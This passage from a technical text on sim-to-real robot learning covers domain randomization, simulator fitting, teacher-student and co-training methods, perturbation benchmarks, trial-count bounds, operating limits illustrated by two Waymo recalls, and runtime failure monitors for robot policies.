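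Grip and mass are continuous, so a random draw will almost never match the real system exactly. For this case, Chen and colleagues replace the factor M with 1/ν, where ν is the probability of drawing a world close to the real one, and add a small term for the remaining difference. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) object in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that ν is rarely large enough in continuous domains for the bound to be useful. Suppose a draw counts as close when each parameter is within a window one-tenth as wide as its range. With ten independent parameters, ν is 10⁻¹⁰, and with 95 it is 10⁻⁹⁵, which makes the guarantee meaningless.

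Yet the policy trained with 95 randomized parameters worked on the real arm. The bound covers the worst case, in which every parameter matters separately. In practice, a policy's success may depend on only a few combinations of parameters, such as the one that determines how far the puck slides after a push.

A more practical weakness of averaging over p(c) is that training can produce a policy that fails in a rare condition. Suppose 5% of the simulated floors are slippery, the policy has no memory, and a collision counts as much as a 10 s delay. Always slowing down as if the floor were slippery adds 1.1 s on the other 95% of floors, or 1.0 s on average. Always braking as if the floor were dry causes a collision on the slippery 5%, which counts as 0.5 s on average. Domain randomization favors the lower average, so the vehicle hits the obstacle on every slippery floor even though it trained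 on them.

Robust training, which Hu and colleagues analyse, minimises the largest loss instead of the average one:

π = argmin over π of max over c of [V_c(π) − V*_c].

V_c(π) is the policy's expected total cost in world c, and V*_c is the lowest cost any policy could achieve there. Subtracting V*_c keeps training from concentrating on worlds where every policy has a high cost and there may be nothing to improve. In the example, the cautious policy's largest loss is 1.1 s and the other policy's is 10 s, so robust training chooses the cautious one.

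They prove that the robust policy's shortfall is at most about √(δH), where δ measures the complexity of the set of simulators. The bound doesn't depend on how often a random draw lands near the real system. But it applies only to linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, which excludes most robots that make and break contact. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum and that the real system is in the set. An engineer who can't solve the min-max problem can still change p(c). In the example, the average favours the cautious policy once slippery floors make up more than about 10% of training runs.

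Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, change how training uses the random draws. Their robot must catch a ball on a flat plate, which leaves very little time to infer the ball's properties from its motion. They apply the same robot action to a set of simulated balls with different properties and update the policy using the average reward. They report that a set of about ten can be enough. For the braking vehicle, this would mean sending one brake command to ten simulated vehicles, each on a different floor. The method encourages actions that work across the whole set, which suits fast tasks, but a policy with time to identify the floor can do better by adjusting to it.

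### Fitting the simulator to the real system

In system identification, the engineer runs the same commands in the simulator and on the machine, then adjusts the simulator's parameters until the two behave the same way. In the cautious trial at 5 m/s, for example, a stopping distance of 4.2 m implies a grip of 25/(2 × 9.81 × 4.2), or 0.3, so one run is enough to correct the simulator for that floor.

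A step-by-step comparison is harder for a walking robot, because a slightly different first step soon leads to a different sequence of footfalls. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) instead compares distributions of joint positions, joint velocities and policy actions, ignoring the order of the values. Recording these requires no external cameras. The method calculates the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real values for each joint. When the two lists of readings are equally long, this means sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between entries at the same position. If the simulated speeds are 1, 5 and 3 and the real ones are 6, 2 and 4, the sorted lists differ by 1 at every position, so the distance is 1.

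A search program then tries changes to the simulator and keeps those that reduce the distance. It can change fixed parameters such as joint friction, or learn a residual actuator model, a small network that adds a correction to each joint's torque based on recent movement. The researchers then continue training the policy in the adjusted simulator.

Which of these methods works depends on how the simulator differs from the robot. In tests where a second simulator stood in for the real robot, fitting six friction and inertia parameters almost closed the gap when only those parameters were wrong, whereas policies trained with the more flexible networks did no better than the original. When the researchers added a spring to one leg, no setting of the six parameters could reproduce its effect, and policies trained after fitting them did much worse than the original. A policy trained with the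 residual actuator model performed about as well as one trained on the true spring. Fitting a simulator to good data can therefore make a policy worse if the simulator's parameters can't represent the real dynamics.

For the hardware test, Dao and Fern tied a real spring to one leg of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and recorded 64 runs of four seconds each. The original policy drifted by about 2 m when told to walk forwards or backwards at 1 m/s and failed when told to walk sideways in one direction. After training in the fitted simulator, the policy completed every command with position errors of about 0.5 m or less, though its heading was off by as much as 22°. In a second experiment, an unmodified Go2 walked on its hind legs. Its forward drift while walking sideways fell from 1.2 m to 0.2 m, but its drift during one turn rose from almost nothing to about 0.3 m. The researchers measured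 positions by hand, to within about 5 cm.

The method failed on Digit, a humanoid robot that fell whenever it was told to walk backwards. The recordings contained no successful backward steps, so the fitted simulator did not reproduce the cause of the falls, and the retrained policy fell in the same way. Adding the falls to the data would not have solved the problem, because the search can match them by making the simulated robot fall for any reason.

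A fitted simulator is reliable only near the conditions in the recordings. Correcting the grip to 0.3 is right for the floor where the vehicle made its trial run, but not for the next hall or for the same floor after it dries. Fitting therefore suits properties that stay constant, such as a particular vehicle's brake delay, while properties that change in service need to be randomized. Dao and Fern used both methods, randomizing floor friction and the robot's mass and joint gains during training.

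### Teachers with information the robot lacks

In teacher-student training, a teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning with privileged information from the simulator, such as the exact grip and the position of every object. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only what the real sensors will provide. This second phase often uses DAgger, with the teacher as the expert.

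A student cannot copy a decision that depends on something it can't infer, a problem that researchers call the realizability gap. A teacher that knows how much grip the floor has brakes 12 m from the obstacle only if the floor is slippery, so a student that can't tell the floors apart receives contradictory labels. Giving the student memory doesn't fully solve this on its own, because the teacher never needs to test its brakes and so never demonstrates the short test that would be the student's best move.

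In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-based policy directly on the task reward, without a teacher. Their method, DRIFT, limited the computation needed for training by freezing a pretrained image network. The critic still received privileged information, but the policy learned from the results of its own actions, so it never had to copy decisions it couldn't reproduce. They compared DRIFT with a two-phase version that used the same architecture, observations and amount of computation.

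In simulation under the training conditions, DRIFT's average success rate was only about 9% higher, in relative terms, than the two-phase policy's. The researchers then tested both policies outside the training range by quadrupling object masses, widening the range of starting positions, shifting the camera view and pushing the gripper. The two-phase policy lost about 42% of its original success rate, and DRIFT lost about 14%. The methods also differed much more on a real arm than in simulation.

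| Task | DRIFT, simulation | Two phases, simulation | DRIFT, real arm | Two phases, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 99.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 99.3% | 93.6% | 76.7% | 30.0% |
| Insert a peg | 82.3% | 78.5% | 66.7% | 23.3% |

When four unfamiliar objects replaced the cube, DRIFT succeeded in 88.8% of real trials and the two-phase policy in 50.0%. The real results come from the best of three training runs for each method, with 20 or 30 trials per task, so an engineer who trains a policy only once should expect a lower success rate.

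The realizability gap is probably not the whole explanation, because the student did almost as well as DRIFT under the training conditions. Marangola and colleagues suggest that learning from reward produces more robust behaviour than imitation does, but they did not isolate the cause. The choice of image network also made a large difference in real trials. With two other frozen networks, DRIFT still inserted the peg in about 73% of simulated trials but in only 3.3% and 10.0% of real ones.

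### Combining simulated practice with real demonstrations

When some real demonstrations exist, training can use them alongside the simulator. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, did this with two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on four tabletop tasks. For each task they collected 20 to 50 real demonstrations and generated 1,000 simulated ones. The first stage of their method, RL-Co, imitates a mixture of both. The second uses reinforcement learning in the simulator while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations, with the loss

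L = L_RL + β·L_real.

L_RL rewards success in simulation, L_real is the imitation loss on real data, and β balances the two. The imitation term keeps the policy from fitting simulated images and movements so closely that it stops working on the real robot.

| Training | OpenVLA, average real success | π0.5, average real success |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Imitation of real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
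| RL-Co | 64.0% | 66.1% |

The gains varied by task. For π0.5, success at opening a drawer rose from 10% with mixed imitation to 65% with RL-Co. On a pick-and-place task, success was 71.9% with real demonstrations alone, 68.8% when simulated demonstrations were added, and 81.3% with RL-Co. The simulated demonstrations were still necessary, because without them in the first stage, reinforcement learning in the second stage had made almost no progress after three million steps. Shi and colleagues evaluated one trained model per condition in two sessions, so the results don't show how much success varies between training runs.

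They also tested a version of π0.5 trained with heavy visual randomization and no real data, which succeeded in only 10.9% of real pick-and-place trials. This is weak evidence against randomization in general. Their randomization varied tabletop and background textures, with 21 of each. DRIFT used about 27,000 natural images as backgrounds, randomized friction and lighting, and started from a simulator with calibrated cameras and motors. It picked up its cube in every real trial without any real demonstrations.

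Real demonstrations help only with the conditions they contain. If all of them come from a dry floor and the policy can't detect grip, L_real trains it to brake late while the simulator trains it to brake early. The demonstrations have to include slippery floors, or the policy needs some way to tell the floors apart.

### What wider ranges cost

A wider range can make a policy overcautious. In the braking example, lowering the minimum grip from 0.3 to 0.2 makes the policy without memory lose 1.9 s on each dry stop instead of 1.1 s. A wider range also makes training harder, because doubling the range of each of ten independent parameters makes a draw near the real system 1,024 times less likely. In their review of the field, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note that the computation needed to evaluate a policy over all the conditions grows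 exponentially with the number of parameters.

Engineers usually choose the ranges by hand, and a range that leaves out the real value may give false confidence. A factor missing from the simulator is a greater problem, because no choice of ranges includes it. The Go2 policy trained with randomized mass, gains and friction, but the robot still drifted by 2 m with a spring on its leg. Randomization can sometimes cover an omission if the missing factor has a similar effect to one the simulator varies, but engineers can't count on this. When Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, the policy still succeeded in 91% of trials. The packet lowered the friction, which had varied widely in training.

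### Choosing the factors and their ranges

The engineer can start with the factors she has already extended one at a time and use site measurements to decide how to treat each one.

1. **Select the factors.** She includes those that change the best action somewhere in their plausible range, so grip and brake delay go in and payload can stay fixed. She also includes timing and sensor noise, given how much they mattered on the real arm. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a small set based on prior knowledge.

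2. **Measure what stays constant.** If repeated tests of the vehicle give brake delays between 0.15 and 0.25 s, she randomizes over that interval. At 10 m/s, it still represents a difference of 1 m in stopping distance. For sensor noise, she analyses recorded readings, because too little simulated noise has no effect and too much prevents learning.

3. **Set ranges for what changes in service.** She measures grip in different halls, and after cleaning or rain, then extends the range to cover plausible conditions that she did not happen to measure. She does not narrow it to the average floor, since the policy has to handle the worst one.

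4. **Choose how often each value occurs.** Drawing μ uniformly from 0.3 to 0.8 gives only 25% of runs a stopping distance above 12 m. Drawing 1/μ uniformly over the same floors raises this to 47%, because stopping distance is proportional to 1/μ. For masses and damping, where a halving matters about as much as a doubling, she can sample on a logarithmic scale.

5. **Break misleading correlations.** She draws floor colour and stripe position independently of grip and obstacle distance. She keeps the links that physics requires, so a heavier load also presses harder on the floor, and rules out impossible values such as negative masses.

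6. **Decide when each value changes.** Drawing new values once per episode is the usual choice, though Muratore and colleagues note that it has no rigorous justification. If grip never changes during an episode, a policy with memory may learn to test the floor once and trust the result. For a building with wet patches, some simulated runs should cross from one grip to another.

7. **Check what the range costs.** She compares the policy on ordinary dry floors with one trained only on those floors. If the wide range has made it much slower, she first gives it memory or a grip sensor, which can recover most of the lost time. If that is not possible, she can lower the vehicle's speed limit or keep it out of the most slippery areas. Narrowing the range in the simulator without restricting where the vehicle drives would only hide the risk.

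## Testing before deployment and setting limits on use

An engineer can put a controller with known weaknesses into service if she can keep it out of the conditions where it fails. For example, the vehicle that always brakes at 8 m is safe at 10 m/s on dry floors and below about 6.9 m/s on slippery ones. To set such limits, she needs tests that find the failures and enough trials to trust the results.

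### What a pass shows

Before the first trial, the engineer sets the policy version, the test conditions and the success criterion, such as stopping at least 0.5 m short of the obstacle. If the vehicle passes, she knows that this version met the criterion in those conditions. She needs separate evidence for a later version, a higher speed or an untested floor.

Tests have to vary every factor that can change the best action at the deployment site, over the range the site can produce. Tests in environments drawn from the same simulator settings as the training environments show how well training worked but reveal little about the site. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) describes this weakness in the LIBERO benchmark, whose test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as its training tasks and only slightly different starting positions. Policies that scored above 90% on the benchmark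 failed when the researchers moved the target object further. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5's success rate fell to zero soon after 0.4. When the researchers removed the object, the robot still closed its gripper where the object used to be.

A test on too few cases can also favour the wrong method. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang et al., 2022) compared four learned traffic-signal controllers with two simple non-learning ones at 164 intersections from Salt Lake City, weighting each intersection by how common its type is. The score was the average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed schedule, so anything below 1 was an improvement. One learned method, IPPO, scored 0.84 at the single intersection that represented earlier published results, but 1.7 across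 all 164. Both simple controllers beat all four learned ones. The researchers trained each learned method separately for every intersection, so the results varied because the method itself worked better in some places than others, not because a policy had moved to an unfamiliar intersection.

A success rate averaged over different conditions is accurate only if the average weights each condition by how often it occurs in deployment. Suppose a vehicle always stops on dry floors and never on slippery ones. It succeeds in 95% of runs if 5% of floors are slippery, but in only 50% if half of them are. An engineer who records the results for dry and slippery floors separately can see that the vehicle never stops on slippery ones, and can recalculate the average for a new site without repeating the tests.

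### Benchmarks that perturb robot policies

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors in LIBERO one at a time and tested ten policies. The table gives success rates for three of the policies.

| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
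| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

One could not predict from the first row that UniVLA would almost always fail from a new viewpoint. Sensor design explains some of the differences. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera succeeded in 16.8% of runs from new viewpoints, compared with 59.7% for the version in the table.

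A small drop in performance does not always mean that a policy handles a change well. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when its instructions were reworded, but on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When the researchers changed both the instruction and the goal to a different object in the same scene, its success fell almost to zero. It had tolerated the new wording partly because it made little use of the instruction. A perturbation test should therefore include some changes that call for a different action.

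These scores date from 2025, and newer policies do much better. None of the ten policies exceeded 50.3% with altered starting poses, whereas *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for its own policy. However, large viewpoint changes and scene rearrangements remain difficult. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy with no additional training on the altered tasks succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and 80.03% of all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. Developers can choose methods that happen to do well on a public benchmark, so the engineer should keep some test conditions of her own that nobody used during development.

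In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added faults to the robot's own measurements and to the execution of its commands. They applied 22 perturbations at three strengths to 40 tasks, and compared each run with an unperturbed run of the same task from the same random seed. The success rates of seven policies fell from 79–97% without perturbations to 40–63% with them. The policies' ranking also changed. AVA-VLA was slightly ahead of CogACT without perturbations (95.0% against 94.0%) but well behind with them (49.7% against 58.3%).

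Late commands reduced every policy's success rate more than lost ones did. On average, the policies kept 48% of their unperturbed success rate when commands arrived late and 70% when some never arrived. For a system whose brakes respond slowly, the delay result is therefore more informative than the overall score, in which 10 of the 22 perturbations concern the camera image.

Testing a perturbation at several strengths shows whether a policy degrades gradually or suddenly. With mild, medium and strong motion blur, π0.5 kept 67.0%, 35.6% and 0.5% of its unperturbed success rate. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at all three strengths. A loss that appears with mild blur and never grows may have a cause other than the blur, such as a difference in how the test software runs perturbed episodes. An engineer can check for this by running the perturbation at zero strength, which should reproduce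 the unperturbed score.

To detect failures that need two changes at once, Fei and colleagues define a gap from four success rates: s₀₀ with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ with one change each, and s₁₁ with both. If S is the sum of the four, their definition simplifies to

(s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S².

The gap is zero when the effects of the two changes multiply. For example, if each change alone reduces success from 100% to 80%, a gap of zero means 64% success with both. A negative gap means that the combination is harder than expected from the separate results. At 10 m/s, the braking vehicle stops in time on a 5% downward slope with a grip of 0.8, and on a level floor with a grip of 0.65. With both the slope and the lower grip, it hits the obstacle at 2.4 m/s. The success rate is 1 with neither change, 1 with each change alone and 0 with both, and the gap is −1/9.

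### Searching for the failure boundary

If one factor decides the outcome, repeated halving finds the boundary in fewer tests than lowering the factor in small steps. The vehicle fails at 10 m/s with a grip of 0.3 and passes with 0.8, so the engineer tests 0.55, halfway between, and the vehicle fails. It then passes at 0.675, fails at 0.613, passes at 0.644 and fails at 0.628. These five tests place the boundary between 0.628 and 0.644. The method works because more grip always helps and the same test always gives the same result.

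With many factors and some randomness, the engineer needs a broader search. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, describes one for a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects:

1. Run 10,000 trials spread evenly over eight factors, including friction, mass, object size and number of obstacles.
2. Divide the range of each continuous factor into ten bins, and keep the bins in which 30% to 70% of trials succeed.
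3. Run another 10,000 trials within those ranges, where success is least predictable.

The success rate was 33.3% in the first round and 63.9% in the second. Kim then fitted a model that predicts failure. Its AUROC rose from 0.754 with the first round alone to 0.780 with both, a small gain, some of which may come simply from having more data. The model puts the boundary at the friction

μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

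for an object of mass m in kilograms. This gives 0.56 for a 0.5 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. The robot still fails half of its attempts on this boundary, so a safe operating limit has to be well inside it. The equation also applies only to the controller that Kim tested, which followed a fixed script in simulation.

Looking at one factor at a time in step 2 can miss a dangerous combination of factors. Suppose a vehicle fails only when its speed is in the top fifth of the range and the grip is in the bottom fifth. Every single-factor bin then has a success rate of at least 80%, so the second round would not concentrate on that combination unless the engineer adds it herself.

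### How well simulated tests predict real ones

Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, directly compared tests in simulation with tests on a real robot arm. The SO-101 is a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120–150. The simulation was a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular real arm and its surroundings. Hickok ran four learned policies and one language-model agent on 45 arrangements of objects, first in the twin and then on the real arm. None of them had trained on real data from that arm. The agent wrote its own control code and used one of the learned policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

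| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 9 points |

Every controller succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Because the difference varies so much, the engineer cannot correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulated and real runs of the same arrangement had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the controller. When the outcomes differed, the controller succeeded only in simulation 57 times and only on the real arm 10 times.

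The five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real arm, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But π0.5 and MolmoAct2 were only one success apart on the real arm, so a repeat could easily reverse them. Hickok treats the result as evidence that simulation can rank policies and recommends reading simulated success rates as upper bounds. The upper-bound reading fits these five, but a different simulator could underestimate a policy. The ranking result may not hold for other simulators either. Hickok cites a later study in which SIMPLER, an established simulator for such comparisons, agreed only weakly with new real trials.

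In an earlier comparison, Hickok trained one policy on real demonstrations and tested it in the real setting, then trained a second on simulated demonstrations and tested it in simulation. The two policies' success rates across 15 combinations of task and object type had a correlation of 0.86, so the simulated twin was also a good guide to which conditions were difficult.

Part of the difference arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and robots kept knocking it out of place. Hickok thinks this largely explains the low real success rates on tasks that used the bin. An engineer who compares individual pairs of runs can find such errors and correct the simulator. She also has to check what the test's time limit excludes. Here it excluded the time the language model spent computing, during which the arm held still, but a moving vehicle cannot pause while its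 controller computes.

A good score in one simulator may not carry over to another. A GR00T policy that Kim fine-tuned succeeded in 97.65% of runs on part of LIBERO but in none of ROBOGATE's 68 industrial scenarios. Kim attributes this to the change of simulator, but the tasks also differed, so the cause is unclear.

### How many trials are enough

If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

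p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure raises that bound to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

This bound applies only to the mix of conditions she sampled. If slippery floors make up 5% of the tests but half of the runs in service, the largest density ratio is again 10, and the failure rate in service could be as high as 10 × 1% = 10%. If none of the test floors were slippery, 300 trials without a failure give no bound for a building that has slippery floors.

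The trials also have to be independent. If she makes ten runs in each of 30 halls, and the hall's floor determines the outcome, she has tested only 30 independent cases, not 300, and the bound is 9.5%.

Passing the test is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when a team has tried several policies. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials. If a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The team should therefore choose its policy with one set of trials and measure the failure rate with another.

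Comparing two policies on real machines usually takes more trials than researchers can practically run. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, trained robot policies on simulated failures, labelled by how far the robot got before failing, and evaluated them on a real arm. In unfamiliar conditions, their version of π0.5 succeeded in 65 of 90 runs (72.2%), compared with 61 of 90 (67.8%) for a version trained with PPO. The 95% intervals are about 62–80% and 58–77%, so these runs don't establish which policy is better.

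### Turning test results into operating limits

For driverless cars, engineers call the conditions in which a system may operate its operational design domain. The engineer can set one for the braking vehicle by working out the highest speed at which it stops within 8 m. With brakes that respond t seconds late, that is the speed v for which

vt + v²/(2μg) = 8.

| Lowest grip on the route | Highest speed, no brake delay | Highest speed, 0.25 s delay |
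|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.2 m/s | 9.4 m/s |
| 0.5 | 8.9 m/s | 7.7 m/s |
| 0.3 | 6.9 m/s | 6.2 m/s |

If some brakes respond up to 0.25 s late, she might allow 9 m/s where the floor is reliably dry and 6 m/s everywhere else, then confirm both limits with tests on real floors. These speeds leave little spare distance, so she would need to lower them further to allow for slopes or to meet the 0.5 m stopping criterion.

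The vehicle cannot measure grip before it brakes, so a limit has to be based on something the operator knows in advance, such as the time since cleaning. Suppose 10 of every 100 planned trips would meet a slippery floor. A rule against driving soon after cleaning cancels nine of them, along with nine dry trips. Of the 82 remaining trips, one still meets a slippery floor. The rule makes slippery trips rarer, but a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s on the remaining one is as likely to crash as before. The engineer may therefore also need a speed limit, and alarms that detect a change during operation can catch some of the cases her rules miss.

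### Two Waymo recalls

In 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, restricted their operation after two kinds of failure on public roads. The first involved standing water. On 20 April, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater from a creek swept the vehicle away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo vehicle had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April.

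The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the second incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its vehicles from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. These limits resembled the rule about cleaning because the company could act on a forecast and a location before any vehicle reached the water. As of the 6 May filing, Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and no later filing describing one appears to be public.

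Random testing would probably miss a condition as rare as a flooded road, so the tester has to create it deliberately. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to a company statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). At that volume, a condition that arises once in 100,000 trips would come up about five times a week, but 300 randomly chosen test trips would have only a 0.3% chance of including it.

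The second recall concerned freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which vehicles drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

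Waymo's limit on freeway driving was temporary. The company began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority over other freeway hazards and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and made more remote assistance possible.

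The new software may not have solved the whole problem. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports a further recall in November after vehicles entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. According to Hale, Waymo had no final remedy yet and was keeping its vehicles off freeways. The article is a secondary source, and it is not clear whether the new events had the same cause as the earlier ones.

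Waymo left the field for the cause blank in both the flood filing and the July construction-zone filing, so the public record does not show whether a learned component was at fault, or whether floods and lane closures were rare in its training data. The vehicle in the flood case detected the water, so a missing sensor probably wasn't the cause. In the construction zones, Waymo's description suggests the vehicles may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to other hazards, or both. Both recalls illustrate how a condition that is irrelevant on most trips can determine the right action on a few, but they are not evidence that covariate shift caused the failures.

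## Detecting shift while the controller runs

A monitor can catch some of the slippery trips that the engineer's rules let through. At each time step it computes a score from the sensor readings or from the controller, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Depending on the method, the score measures whether the inputs have changed, whether the change matters to the task, or whether the policy is about to fail. These do not always happen together. New paint on the walls changes every camera image, but the vehicle still stops in time. On a wet floor, the speed and distance readings stay normal until the vehicle brakes, and it then hits the obstacle.

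### Whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent readings with a batch from training. For a single variable, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of readings below each value. Suppose the engineer records the deceleration in each run, and slippery floors go from 5% of runs to 50%. The largest gap is then about 0.45. With 100 independent runs in each batch, a gap above 0.19 would occur by chance only about 5% of the time, so the test detects the change easily. But by the time she has 100 recent runs, about 50 have been on slippery floors. She can't use 100 readings from a single approach, because readings a tenth of a second apart are not independent.

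For images, or for many sensors at once, she can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within each batch with similarity between the batches:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are training inputs, y and y′ are recent ones, and k is a function that gets smaller as two inputs get further apart. If the two distributions are the same, the result is zero.

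To raise an alarm during a run, the monitor must score each observation individually. It can use −log p_train(x) from a density model fitted to the training inputs, which is high for rare inputs. It can also use the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the training inputs, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested two related scores computed from the internal values of the robot policy π0.5. PCA-KMeans groups the values from successful runs into clusters and measures the distance from a new value to the nearest cluster centre. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed network with random weights. The first network trains only on successful runs, so its error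 tends to grow on unfamiliar inputs.

The tests covered 12 LIBERO-PRO task suites with altered positions, surroundings or objects, with 500 runs per suite. The AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones ranged from 0.362 to 0.948 for PCA-KMeans and from 0.542 to 0.968 for RND. A value below 0.5 means that successful runs tended to look more unusual than failed ones. On a real arm that had learned to pick up a green cup and now had to pick up a black one, RND was the best of five detectors, with an AUROC of 0.948. Novelty may predict failure better when the robot has only one task, but an engineer can't assume that it will predict failure well.

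### Whether the change matters to the task

Disagreement between models, which LEEP uses to decide when to explore, can also serve as a sign that a change matters. Training several large robot policies is expensive, so Lee and Har create variants of a single policy. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), works as follows:

1. Before the run, draw four random changes to selected weight matrices. Each change has the form σABᵀ/√d, where d is the number of inputs to the matrix, A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, and σ sets the strength.
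2. At each decision, compute the planned actions of the original policy and the four variants, with the same random noise in the action generator.
3. Take the variance across the five plans, average it over all the planned actions, and average the result over the last five decisions.

The robot carries out only the original policy's actions. PFD averaged an AUROC of 0.866 across the 12 suites, compared with 0.814 for sampling several plans from the unchanged policy. PFD requires no training, but the researchers needed failed runs to choose σ. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where the AUROC fell to 0.40 at σ = 0.3.

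Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the original policy never learned to use grip, its variants may all brake at 8 m too.

The monitor can also compare the vehicle's motion with a dynamics model's prediction. In the 0.2 s brake test from 10 m/s, a model of the dry floor overestimates the loss of speed on the slippery floor by 0.98 m/s. The engineer uses the stopping distance to choose the error that triggers an alarm. A policy that brakes at 8 m is safe down to a grip of about 0.64, where the error is 0.31 m/s, so she uses that error as the threshold. At a grip of 0.7 the error is 0.20 m/s, and the alarm correctly stays off.

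The alarm also has to come in time. If the vehicle first brakes 8 m from the obstacle, then after 0.2 s it has about 6 m left and needs 15 m to stop. If it tests its brakes at 20 m instead, it has 18 m left after the same delay and can stop with 3 m to spare.

### Whether the policy is about to fail

Many robot policies plan a short sequence of h actions, carry out the first k, and then plan again. Successive plans therefore overlap in h − k actions, and a large change in the overlapping part suggests that the policy is behaving erratically. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses this change in a detector called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency).

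Comparing one plan with the next would be misleading, because a policy may have two good ways round an obstacle and choose between them at random. STAC therefore draws a batch of plans at each decision and measures the statistical distance D between successive batches, for example with MMD. It adds up the distances over the run:

η = D(P₀, P₁) + D(P₁, P₂) + …,

where each term compares the distributions of the actions that two successive plans have in common.

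STAC can't detect a policy that steadily does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. For these failures, Agia gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 s on average to answer, which is fast enough for a robot that is stuck but not for one about to hit something. The complete monitor, Sentinel, runs both detectors in parallel and raises an alarm if either detects a failure.

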